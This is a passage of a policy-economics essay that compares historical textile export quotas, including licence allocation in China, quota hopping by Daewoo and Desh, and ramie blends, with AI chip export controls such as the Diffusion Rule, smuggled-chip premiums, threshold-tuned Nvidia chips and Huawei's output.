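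When the quotas ended, existing exporters lost 12 percentage points of market share, compared with the same products in markets without quotas. Most of that share went to firms that already exported other goods and began selling the product in that market. If the most productive firms had held the licences, they should have gained the most when the quotas ended, because licences hold back the cheapest producers most. A $2 licence adds 40% to the cost of a $5 shirt but only 10% to the cost of a $20 shirt.

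State-owned firms lost about 15 percentage points of share to private firms. In 2004 their average share was about 62% where there was a quota and 53% where there was none. By 2005 the difference had disappeared. State-owned firms were only a fifth to a third as productive as private exporters, so the quota system had been giving extra business to some of the least efficient firms in the industry.

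Khandelwal and colleagues then used a model to separate the productivity lost to the quotas themselves from the productivity lost by giving licences to the wrong firms. They compared political allocation of licences, an auction, and a market with no quotas. Replacing political allocation with an auction accounted for 71% of the total productivity gain, and removing the quotas accounted for the other 29%. They put the total gain at about 21%, so an auction alone would have raised productivity by about 15 percentage points with the quotas unchanged.

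The 71% is less certain than the loss of market share. Khandelwal and colleagues did not know how the government had chosen firms, so they assumed an allocation that reproduced the observed effect of new entrants on prices. Their productivity figures are averages for each type of owner. The government may also have had other goals, such as jobs in poorer provinces. It seems unlikely, though, that the existing exporters lacked the capacity to expand, since they had known the date for ten years.

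### Premiums on smuggled chips

One case in Epoch AI's database gives both an original price and a resale price. A seller in China charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips that had originally cost about $50 million:

premium per chip = ($103 million − $50 million) ÷ 2,000 = $26,500

The gain of $26,500 per chip is slightly more than the original price of $25,000, but it is an upper limit on the smuggler's profit. Smugglers pay for freight, false documents and front companies, and several middlemen may share what is left. They also lose some shipments. If officials seized a quarter of the chips, the average gain per chip bought would fall to about $13,600, before any other costs. Part of the premium is therefore payment for risk that a legal licence holder would not bear.

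In another case, 4,800 chips were bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million, a premium of only $10,400 each. The resale prices were similar, at about $51,500 per chip in the first case and $47,900 in the second. The premiums differed mainly because the second seller had paid more per chip. An earlier middleman had perhaps already taken a profit.

Prices rose much further in 2026. The table shows prices for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They come from a Reuters report (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026); TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which repeats prices that traders gave the Financial Times; and two later articles, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

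| Time | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | about $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| Around mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | not stated | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |
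| Early December 2026 | $3 million, but out of stock | not stated | not stated | 方 |

The American prices don't quite match, probably because the reports describe different versions of the server or different sellers.

Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the rise up to April mainly to fast-growing Chinese demand for running AI models and to the Supermicro prosecution in March, which had frightened off suppliers. Prices of older hardware rose too. Servers with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Five year old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*. Companies that already owned such servers made a large gain without smuggling anything that year.

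The $3 million price is hard to reconcile with what people pay to rent the same hardware. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $28,000. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan could recover the price in about three years, but a buyer who paid $3 million would need about nine. Chinese rents have risen since, by nearly 10% in the second half of November alone. But even at the American rate of $7.19 per chip-hour, with free electricity and every chip always in use, a $3 million server would take six years to pay for itself. Either rents in China are now far above American ones, or very few people are paying $3 million.

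Stan (2026) also reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went on sale after the American remote-access rule of November. If these came from foreign data centres that had lost Chinese customers, the rule may have lowered prices outside China while raising them inside. American rental prices for the B300 did fall by about 7% between October and late November, though 方 attributes this to plentiful supply in the United States.

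A quota would probably produce smaller premiums than this near-ban, but its licence holders could collect them legally.

### The American government's 25% share

When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it asked for 25% of the sales revenue. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government planned to collect the money as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. The courts may have to decide whether this is legal.

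*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a reported price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers, of which the US government would receive $6,750. It estimates that the 50% ceiling on H200 exports would allow 787,000 to 1 million chips, so the government could collect $5.3 billion to $6.8 billion.

This does not look much like a tax on quota rent, because Nvidia was apparently charging Chinese buyers less than American ones. The H200 sold for $27,000 in China and about $30,000 to $34,000 online in the United States, although large American customers negotiate discounts and some may have paid less than $27,000. If Nvidia did not raise its price to cover the government's share, that share came out of its own revenue, leaving it with $20,250 per chip.

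There may still have been a rent, but the Chinese buyers would have received it. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, at least twice what the ceiling allowed. A buyer who got one for $27,000 would have had a chip that others wanted and couldn't get.

A percentage of the sale price is also a poor way to capture a rent. In the 60,000-chip example, 25% of a $30,000 sale is only $7,500 of the $20,000 gap. If Nvidia raised its price to $50,000, the government would get $12,500 and Nvidia would keep the remaining $7,500 of the gap. A competitive auction of licences would take nearly the whole $20,000 in either case, and the government's income would rise as chips became scarcer.

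Taking a share of sales also gives the government a reason to allow more of them, which is awkward if it limits them for security reasons. The incentive is probably weak, since even $6.8 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of federal tax revenue. The amount collected so far seems to be much smaller. No H200s had been shipped to China by the end of April, and *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes tightly controlled shipments of AI chips as a new development in September.

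### Did the Diffusion Rule favour big cloud companies?

The Diffusion Rule charged nothing for its allowances, so any rent would have gone to the companies that received them. A validated company could have bought chips at the world price and rented them out in a country where other companies couldn't get enough. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to provide, and the quota pushes the local price up to $3. An American company with 140,000 H100e in Malaysia, in use 80% of the time, would earn an extra:

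140,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $1 ≈ $980 million a year

This estimate is probably too high, because the company's own chips and those of other validated companies would lower the price. Large rents would have lasted only if BIS approved very few companies or demand grew faster than those companies could add capacity. Market share was the more reliable benefit, because local competitors without validation could not have grown beyond their small allowances.

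*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2025) calls the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Patel and colleagues expected these companies to get validated status easily, while other cloud companies in middle-tier countries would have had to share a quota that a single cluster costing roughly $1 billion could use up. They thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, and would mainly move chips to the big American companies or back to the United States.

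Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has influenced a regulator to serve its interests. Patel and colleagues show who would have benefited, which does not establish that the beneficiaries influenced the regulator. Some large American companies would also have lost. Oracle's plans far exceeded the limit for a single country, Microsoft's plans for Malaysia were close to it, and Nvidia would have had fewer customers abroad.

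Security was also a serious reason to steer chips towards companies that BIS could audit. Patel and colleagues count 19 certification and policy requirements for validation, including background checks on staff and secure transport. The government could check a few large companies against these standards much more easily than hundreds of small ones.

This argument supports favouring companies that meet high standards, but it is less clear why their nationality should matter so much. A Malaysian company with the same guards and background checks as Microsoft could get only the more limited national status. US officials might reply that they trusted allied governments to help with enforcement, and that Malaysia's government could put pressure on a Malaysian company. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain why the allowances should be free. BIS could in principle have kept the security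 benefits and collected most of the rent by holding an auction open to every company that met the standards, although the constitutional ban on export taxes might have made this difficult.

### Which company in a country could train

How a government divides a quota can decide which company in the country, if any, is able to train a large model. Suppose ten developers in Poland want chips, and the country has the Diffusion Rule's quota of 49,900 H100e. The earlier estimate of two months for 10²⁶ operations assumed that one developer had the whole quota. If each developer gets a tenth, Poland's total computing power is the same, but the run takes about 19 months, which is probably too long to be useful.

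Different allocation methods would probably favour different companies. First come, first served favours whoever has cash and lawyers ready on the first day. Allocation based on past purchases favours established cloud companies over new developers. In an auction, the chips go to the highest bidder, which might be a bank that wants to run finished models. If officials choose, the chips may go to a company with good political connections, and the Chinese textile record suggests that this can exclude the most capable firms for years. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have approved individual licences, so American officials would have had a lot of influence over which Polish companies could grow.

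Trading would correct some of these mistakes, as it did in Hong Kong, but it would work better before the chips were delivered than after. A clothing exporter could buy licences for 1,000 shirts from each of ten firms and use them like a single licence for 10,000. A developer could do the same if companies were free to sell their share of the quota before the chips arrived. American export licences name the buyer, however, so this would have been difficult under the Diffusion Rule. Renting the chips after they had been installed in ten different buildings would be a poor substitute for combining the quota shares beforehand.

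## Moving production to countries with unused quota

A clothing firm whose country had run out of quota could also obey the rules and build a factory somewhere else. This is quota hopping. A transshipper sends finished Chinese shirts through Macau and lies about where workers sewed them. A quota hopper really does sew the shirts in the new country, so the certificate of origin is true and customs officers have no grounds to seize anything. (The African finishing plants described earlier fell somewhere in between.)

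Suppose a Korean firm makes a shirt for $7 at home and pays $2 for a licence to export it. A new factory in a country with spare quota makes the same shirt for $8, because its workers are less experienced and the cloth has to travel further. The firm saves $1 a shirt, so a $1 million factory that makes 500,000 shirts a year pays for itself in two years. The firm may not recover its investment if the importing country puts a tight quota on the new country before then. It may also lose money if all the quotas end, because the new factory is then $1 a shirt more expensive than the old one.

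Hong Kong firms started investing abroad to avoid quotas as early as the late 1950s. Au and Yeung (1999) found in *Production shift for the Hong Kong clothing industry* that these firms chose locations to obtain quotas and privileged market access. The practice later spread well beyond Hong Kong. Vincent Cable, in Hamilton's edited volume, mentions a survey in which 23 of 177 Indian firms had invested or subcontracted abroad.

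### Daewoo and Desh

The best-known case began in 1979, when Daewoo, a South Korean conglomerate, agreed to help a new Bangladeshi company called Desh make shirts for export. Bangladesh had low wages and faced no quotas on its clothing exports, but almost nobody there knew how to make clothes for Western shops. Eaton (2012) says the agreement was meant to avoid American and European quotas, and KALW (2013), a San Francisco radio station, reports that South Korea had reached its own quota around then.

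Rhee and Belot, who drew on interviews in Bangladesh for *Export Catalysts in Low-Income Countries*, give a slightly different motive. Daewoo also made cloth, and import limits on Korean textiles threatened its sales. A Bangladeshi clothing industry would have to import its cloth, and Daewoo could supply both the cloth and the sewing machines. Rhee and Belot think Daewoo might have come even without the quotas if the business had been equally attractive, but this is hard to test.

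Daewoo did not own any of Desh. It agreed to train the workers, install the machines, supervise production and sell the shirts, in return for a royalty of 3% of sales and a commission of 5%. Desh's founder, Noorul Quader, a former senior official, recruited 130 people with good English and at least the equivalent of a junior college education. None had made clothes before. From April to November 1979 they trained at Daewoo's factory in Pusan, first in classes and then on its production lines. Most were going to be supervisors, and only 29 ordinary production workers.

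Desh started production in April 1980 with 450 machines and 500 workers. Foreign shops ordered from Daewoo, whose name they trusted. Daewoo passed the orders to Desh, which sent the shirts directly to the shops. In its first two financial years Desh exported about $670,000 worth of clothes, so Daewoo's royalty and commission were at most about $54,000. This would hardly have paid for eight months of training for 130 people, which supports the view that Daewoo mainly wanted to sell cloth and machines.

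If so, the plan did not work for long. Desh cancelled the five-year agreement in June 1981 and found other suppliers. In the following years 115 of the 130 trainees left Desh, and Rhee and Belot say these trainees set up their own export firms, often competing with Desh. Mottaleb and Sonobe (2011), in *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh*, add that many became traders, who found foreign customers for new factories and taught the factories how to fill orders. Others worked as managers for someone else.

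Mohammadi, a shirt company founded in 1985, hired 12 former Desh employees, who trained its 220 workers in two months. It paid off its start-up loan within about a year and was soon sending Norway 30,000 dozen shirts a year, more than South Korea's entire quota for Norway. *Industrial Development Through Tacit Knowledge Seeding* also finds that later entrants learned the business from experienced workers who came from the pioneering firm, a result the foreign partner had not intended.

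Bangladesh had more than 700 export factories by 1985. The United States imposed quotas that year, although Bangladesh supplied less than 2% of its clothing imports. About 500 of the factories closed, and about 300 reopened after the United States raised the limits in 1986. Before the quotas, quota hopping had given Bangladesh about five years of unrestricted access to the American market, long enough for many people to learn the trade.

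### Hong Kong firms in Mauritius and the Maldives

Mauritius, an Indian Ocean island whose economy had depended mainly on sugar, created a low-tax zone for exporters in 1970. The Development Policy Research Unit's *Policy for Industrial Development* (2002) attributes the investment that followed to cheap labour, freedom from quotas, growing demand in Europe and America, and family ties with Hong Kong. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Textile and Clothing Industry in Sub-Saharan Africa* also says that limits on other exporters brought Hong Kong investors to the island. Clothing industry employment rose from 22,300 in 1982 to 66,000 in 1985, according to Cable.

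Mauritius did face some quotas. Britain, France and Ireland had persuaded it to restrain its exports, and the United States also limited them from 1980. Its main advantage was probably in Europe, where a trade agreement with former colonies exempted many of its knitted clothes from a 17% tariff.

Hong Kong investors, unlike Daewoo, usually kept control of their factories. An executive of a Hong Kong firm, one of the largest employers in Mauritius, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Mauritius Breaks Out of Africa's Poverty* that he could not imagine a Hong Kong investor accepting any other arrangement. But local companies also learned the business. By 1994 unemployment was below 2%, wages had risen, and Mauritian manufacturers had become quota hoppers themselves, moving their basic sewing to Madagascar, which had cheaper workers and no American quotas.

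The Maldives had a much smaller industry, which Cable calls "entirely a creation of the MFA". Hong Kong interests sponsored clothing factories on the island of Gan, and clothes made up 48% of the country's goods exports by 1985. But work in the Maldives added only about 10% to the value of the clothes, and some of that went to foreign supervisors and skilled workers. The country gained about 1,500 jobs, which was useful for a very small economy, but it probably didn't gain much of an industry that could survive without quotas.

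### What moved and what stayed

Sewing moved most easily because it needs many workers, cheap machines and only a few months of training. Design mostly stayed with the customer. Mottaleb and Sonobe describe how Western retailers drew up new designs at their headquarters, sent Bangladeshi factories detailed specifications, and sold the clothes under their own brands.

Cloth was somewhere in between. Bangladesh at first imported nearly all of it, so its net earnings were much lower than its export figures. Later it developed a large supply of yarn and fabric for knitted clothes such as T-shirts, while makers of woven shirts still relied on imports that often came late. Knitwear grew much faster than woven clothes from 1995, and in 2007–08 it earned more for the first time.

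New Bangladeshi factories were slow to develop contacts with foreign buyers. J. H. Koh, a Daewoo supervisor, resigned in 1984 and opened a company in Seoul that found cloth and customers for them. Koh lost clients as they learned to do this themselves, but new ones kept replacing them.

Whitfield, Marslev and Staritz (2021), in *Can Apparel Export Industries Catalyse Industrialisation?*, argue that large Asian clothing companies now run sewing factories in many countries and keep the more valuable work at home. They conclude that a host country develops wider industrial skills only if it has capable firms of its own and local suppliers, particularly of textiles. They also think this has become harder since Daewoo's time, because buyers can now choose from many experienced factories and have less reason to teach new ones.

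### After the quotas ended

After the quotas ended, several countries that were expected to lose market share kept or increased it, and some predicted winners did badly. Many economists had expected the change to be disastrous for small exporters. According to Athukorala and Ekanayake (2014), the usual forecast was that big low-cost countries such as China and India, and countries close to the main markets such as Mexico and Turkey, would take business from everyone else.

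Bangladesh did very well. The table gives some of Mottaleb and Sonobe's figures:

| Financial year | Factories | Workers | Clothing exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | 134 | 40,000 | $0.03 billion |
| 1995–96 | 2,353 | 1.29 million | $2.55 billion |
| 2004–05 | 4,107 | 2.1 million | $5.17 billion |
| 2007–08 | 4,740 | 2.5 million | $10.7 billion |

The count for 1983–84 fits poorly with Rhee and Belot's figure of 700 factories in 1985, but they say most of those opened that year. Exports more than doubled in the three years after the quotas ended, though the new American limits on Chinese clothes probably helped until 2008. Clothes now make up 83% of the country's export earnings, according to *About Garment Industry of Bangladesh*, a page by the trade association BGMEA.

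Other countries did worse. The World Bank reports that exports and clothing jobs fell in Mexico and Honduras, while Sri Lanka exported more with fewer workers. Mauritius's clothing exports fell by 27% between 2004 and 2005 but later recovered.

The effect of ending the quotas depended partly on whether they had been limiting a country's own exports. In the years before the system ended, 81% of Bangladesh's quotas for exports to the United States were binding, compared with none of Honduras's. Ending the system exposed both countries to Chinese competition, but only Bangladesh also gained room to export more.

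Low wages also helped. In 2009 a factory worker in Dhaka earned less than half as much as one in the Philippines, where the clothing industry had declined sharply. But wages don't explain everything, since Turkey's clothing production grew rapidly even though its wages were higher than those in the Philippines. *Sewing Success?* (Lopez-Acevedo and Robertson 2012) links better results to upgrading, meaning a move into better products or more skilled work. It is hard to tell how much upgrading led to better results and how much it followed from them, because successful firms can more easily afford to upgrade.

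The Desh trainees' experience suggests that local ownership also mattered. When Hong Kong investors left a country, they could take their customers with them, while Bangladeshi owners had good reasons to stay and find new ones.

### Data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf

For AI chips, the equivalent of quota hopping is building data centres in countries with unused compute quota, enough electricity and available land. Under the Diffusion Rule, a hundred middle-tier countries would have had combined quotas of about 5 million H100e, more than all the chips outside the United States and China in January 2026. A clothing firm can easily split an order for a million shirts between five countries, but a training run is far harder to split, so a hundred small quotas are much less useful than one large one.

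Malaysia is the clearest example of rapid growth. CSIS projected that its data-centre capacity would reach about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, after doubling roughly every nine months since 2023. This growth began before the United States proposed any country quotas, so quotas did not cause it. Land and power were cheaper than in neighbouring Singapore, which had stopped approving new data centres for several years. American controls on China probably also helped, because Chinese companies could still use the best chips in Malaysia.

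CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the total. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, this could power about 450,000 H100s, nine times Malaysia's quota under the Diffusion Rule, although some of the space was probably for ordinary servers. Other capacity was for American cloud companies. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and sell cloud services. Malaysia therefore hosts far more computing power than its own companies control.

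The American rule of November 2026 makes these projections doubtful. In 1985, the importing country similarly extended its restrictions to Bangladesh, a new location where production had grown too fast. But ByteDance may still be able to use much of its capacity because recommendation systems are exempt.

Gulf governments negotiated for access to chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, would build the first 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. One gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, 14 times the old country quota.

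Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would allow the Emirates 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved a smaller amount, the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. By CSIS's conversion, each allowance was about 132,000 H100e, still more than two and a half times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given either country.

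A quota based on location would count most of the Abu Dhabi campus against the Emirates, even though American companies would use most of it. Those companies would gain cheap power and investment without giving up control of their models. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have restricted such projects much more than its country quota.

### Companies that change nationality

If a quota depends on the nationality of the chips' owner or user, a company may find it easier to move its headquarters than its data centres. DayOne, a data-centre company that CSIS expected to add 415 megawatts in Malaysia by 2026, used to be the international arm of the Chinese company GDS. Around the end of 2024, GDS reduced its stake to a little over a third by bringing in outside investors, and the business took a new name and a base in Singapore. A test based on majority ownership would no longer automatically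 treat DayOne as Chinese. But CSIS expected it to lease much of the new capacity to ByteDance, so the change made little difference to who would use the chips.

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025. Press reports said that it also transferred about 40 core technical staff and dismissed most of the rest of its roughly 120 employees in China. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export-control and investment rules.

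Manus's move shows that a small AI company can relocate its most important staff within months, and that its original government may object. But Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude, so it was not a frontier developer. A leading Chinese developer would probably find it much harder to leave.

Companies in friendly countries would have fewer problems moving. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish developer that needed more than its country's quota could have moved to Berlin, where chips were almost unrestricted, and trained the same model there with the same people. Poland would have lost some of its most ambitious companies, and the quota would have had little effect on what they built.

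### Does hosting chips teach a country to train models?

Bangladeshis learned to run garment factories by working in them. People in a country that hosts data centres could learn to train frontier models in the same way, but only under several conditions that Bangladesh met and most host countries don't.

The Desh trainees ran production lines in Pusan, then handled quality, purchasing and exports at home, so they had direct experience of the work they later sold. Data centre staff, by contrast, install servers, repair cooling systems and replace broken chips. The customer's employees usually choose the training data, design the model and decide what to do when a run goes wrong, and they may never visit the site. Some of the local skills are still valuable, because keeping tens of thousands of chips working together is a difficult part of frontier training, but someone could do that job for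 years without learning how to make a good model.

Daewoo also had a reason to teach Desh, since Desh could not buy much of Daewoo's cloth until it could make shirts. A company that rents chips in Malaysia gains nothing by teaching Malaysians to train competing models. It has good reasons to keep its methods secret, and Daewoo's experience with Desh would discourage it from sharing them.

The cost of starting a new company is probably the largest difference. Rhee and Belot put total investment in Bangladesh's export clothing factories at well below $100 million. That is less than $143,000 for each of about 700 factories, the price of about four H100s, or perhaps a dozen after adjusting for inflation. A group of former Desh employees could raise that much. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would alone cost $3.4 billion, so engineers who leave a data centre with the necessary knowledge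 can't start a frontier developer without an extremely rich backer.

New Bangladeshi factories also had customers waiting, because American quotas limited their strongest competitors. A compute quota limits chips but not sales of foreign models, so a new Malaysian model would have to compete with the best American and Chinese ones from its first day, even in Malaysia.

A host government can improve its chances by reserving some chips for local developers or requiring foreign companies to employ local researchers on real training runs. G42's reported share of the Emirati chips is a step in this direction. The Emirates already had people who could use them. In 2023, two years before the country announced its giant campus, an Abu Dhabi research institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models with published weights. The institute had hired experienced researchers from abroad, given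 them a large budget, and trained the model on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

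## Substitutes, exemptions and getting more from each unit

A quota limits only the goods that fit its legal definition. An exporter can redesign a product so that it no longer fits, or earn more from each unit the quota allows, without using a false label or building a factory abroad. Textile firms did both. Chip companies have similar options, and AI developers can also get the same result from fewer units, which shirt makers could not do.

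### Ramie and silk blends

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement pushed exporters into new fibres, as the earlier cotton agreements had. It covered cotton, wool and man-made fibres, as well as blends in which these made up at least half the weight or most of the value. It left out ramie, an East Asian plant fibre that resembles linen. A sweater of 55% ramie and 45% cotton looked much like a cotton one, but it used up no quota as long as the ramie was also worth more than the cotton.

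Exporters sold more and more ramie and silk-blend clothes in the early 1980s, until governments widened the agreement in 1986 to cover them. Ramie is stiff and creases easily, so most buyers would presumably have chosen cotton at the same price.

The wider agreement gave importing countries the right to limit these goods, but they did not always use it. Brambilla and colleagues list no specific American limit in 2004 on Chinese trousers made of silk blends and plant fibres other than cotton. In 2005 China shipped 15.7 million dozen pairs to the United States, almost as many as the 18.4 million dozen cotton pairs. The United States then set a limit of 17.6 million dozen for 2006. People probably bought some of these trousers because they wanted linen, so the figures don't show how much of the trade was a response to the cotton quota.

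### Dearer clothes, and chips with more memory

Most clothing quotas counted pieces, so a cheap shirt used as much quota as an expensive one. The table compares a $3 licence with a 50% tariff, which also adds $3 to the price of a plain shirt.

| | Plain shirt | Fine shirt | Fine price ÷ plain price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $6 | $18 | 3.0 |
| Licence costing $3 a shirt | $9 | $21 | 2.3 |
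| Tariff of 50% | $9 | $27 | 3.0 |

The licence makes the fine shirt cheaper relative to the plain one, so shops order more fine shirts. Exporters also gain by switching, since a firm with 100,000 licences and a 10% profit on its costs makes $60,000 from plain shirts and $180,000 from fine ones.

If quotas had this effect, ending them should have moved trade back towards cheaper clothes, especially for products that vary a lot in quality. Bernhofen and colleagues tested this with Chinese customs data for 2005. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used the spread of prices across firms selling the same product. After allowing for the number of firms, they found that prices fell more than twice as much for varied products as for uniform ones. Brambilla and colleagues also found that the quality of China's products newly freed from quotas fell relative to that of its other products.

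A wide spread of prices may also mean that low-price newcomers can easily enter the market for a product, and newcomers caused much of the price fall. The evidence that the mix of clothes became cheaper is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual factories started making worse shirts.

A quota in total processing performance (TPP) would similarly favour chips with more memory, which TPP does not count. Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, but about 75% more memory, which it can read about 40% faster. A country that filled its quota with H200s could serve trained models to many more users, but it would gain much less in training, which depends more on arithmetic.

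### Chips designed to fall below a limit

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit American rules, much as exporters chose fibres to fit the textile agreement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The controls of October 2022 covered only chips that both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

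In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Without this limit, a manufacturer could have sold many small chips, each below the TPP limit, for buyers to combine. The new rule's lower category started at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

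The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory about 20% faster. That makes it good for running finished models but poor for training. A developer would need about 670,000 H20s to match the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example. The H800 was much more useful for training, and it helped DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, get close to the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s and wrote its software to work around their slow connections.

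Chips like the H20 would weaken a country quota too. The Diffusion Rule's quotas counted only chips above the main threshold, so India could have imported any number of H20s without using its quota. About 330,000 of them would have doubled the TPP India could get from its quota of 49,900 H100s, and added eight times the memory bandwidth of those H100s.

Regulators can close such gaps, as they did for ramie and later for the H20. But governments also loosen thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one it could export under the 2025 rules, and that allowing H200 exports cut that ratio to 3.54. President Trump had also suggested selling China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that such a chip would have 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power.

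### Splitting orders

Under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption, thirty unrelated buyers who each bought 1,699 H100e a year could together have matched a middle-tier country's whole three-year allowance every year. At the H100's release price, each buyer would have spent about $58 million a year, which a bank, a telephone company or a large university could afford.

Most of these buyers would probably have wanted the chips for themselves, and none could have trained a frontier model alone. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,699 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed access to many buyers' chips, preferably in one building, to train a frontier model.

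The law is less clear at that point. A developer that recruits thirty companies to order chips on its behalf is probably hiding the real buyer, but thirty companies that buy independently and later rent their spare chips to the same developer may have done nothing wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a similar tactic, splitting a training run among several cloud companies to stay under reporting thresholds, to "structuring" in banking, where a customer splits a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the government. American law makes structuring an offence even when the money comes from a legal source. A chip rule could treat coordinated small orders the same way, though officials would still need to prove the coordination.

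### Huawei and other domestic chips

A country can also make its own chips, although China is the only country under tight American controls that does so on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

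The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower kind of memory, and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only 240,000 of the chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

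Even so, 880,000 H100e would be a lot for one developer. It is nominally almost nine times the cluster in the earlier training example, and more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. But many customers share these chips, and half of them are a version designed mainly for processing users' prompts. Huawei's data centre for its own chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

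Software is another problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. For now, domestic chips mostly help Chinese companies follow the frontier and run models for customers, which frees their Nvidia chips for training.

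Chinese-made chips are already replacing imports within China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* repeats a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, and is on course for the largest share of the Chinese market. China has few chips to spare for export, but about 6% of Huawei's 2026 output would match the entire quota of a middle-tier country.

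Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can hold back a rival for long. They point out that Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, and that rival industries in America and continental Europe got the technology anyway. This is a fair warning about the long run, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years, which matter most to a developer trying to train a frontier model now.

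### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, for example by choosing better data or changing a model's design. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 760 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence need 10.5 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, developers who waited two years could use those chips to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today in 14 months of training. If it fell 60-fold each year, they could do so in about two months after waiting one year.

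A developer with less computing power can therefore match today's frontier models later. In a simple model:

delay in years = log(frontier developer's training compute ÷ own training compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
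| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

These delays apply to a model that already exists, but training compute at the frontier has recently grown about fivefold a year. If a quota held one developer's training compute constant, the developer could keep following the frontier, but its delay would grow each year by about a year and a half at the 3-fold rate, and by about five months even at the 60-fold rate.

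The usual reply to the claim that efficiency defeats a quota is that developers with more chips can use the same improvements. If a new method halves the computation needed, a company with 100,000 chips can train a model that would previously have needed 200,000, and its advantage over a company with 10,000 is still tenfold. More chips also make it easier to run the experiments that lead to better methods. This reply is strong when the quota is meant to preserve a lead. It could fail for a while if the smaller developer found a major improvement and kept it secret, but such secrets tend not to last because researchers change jobs and publish papers.

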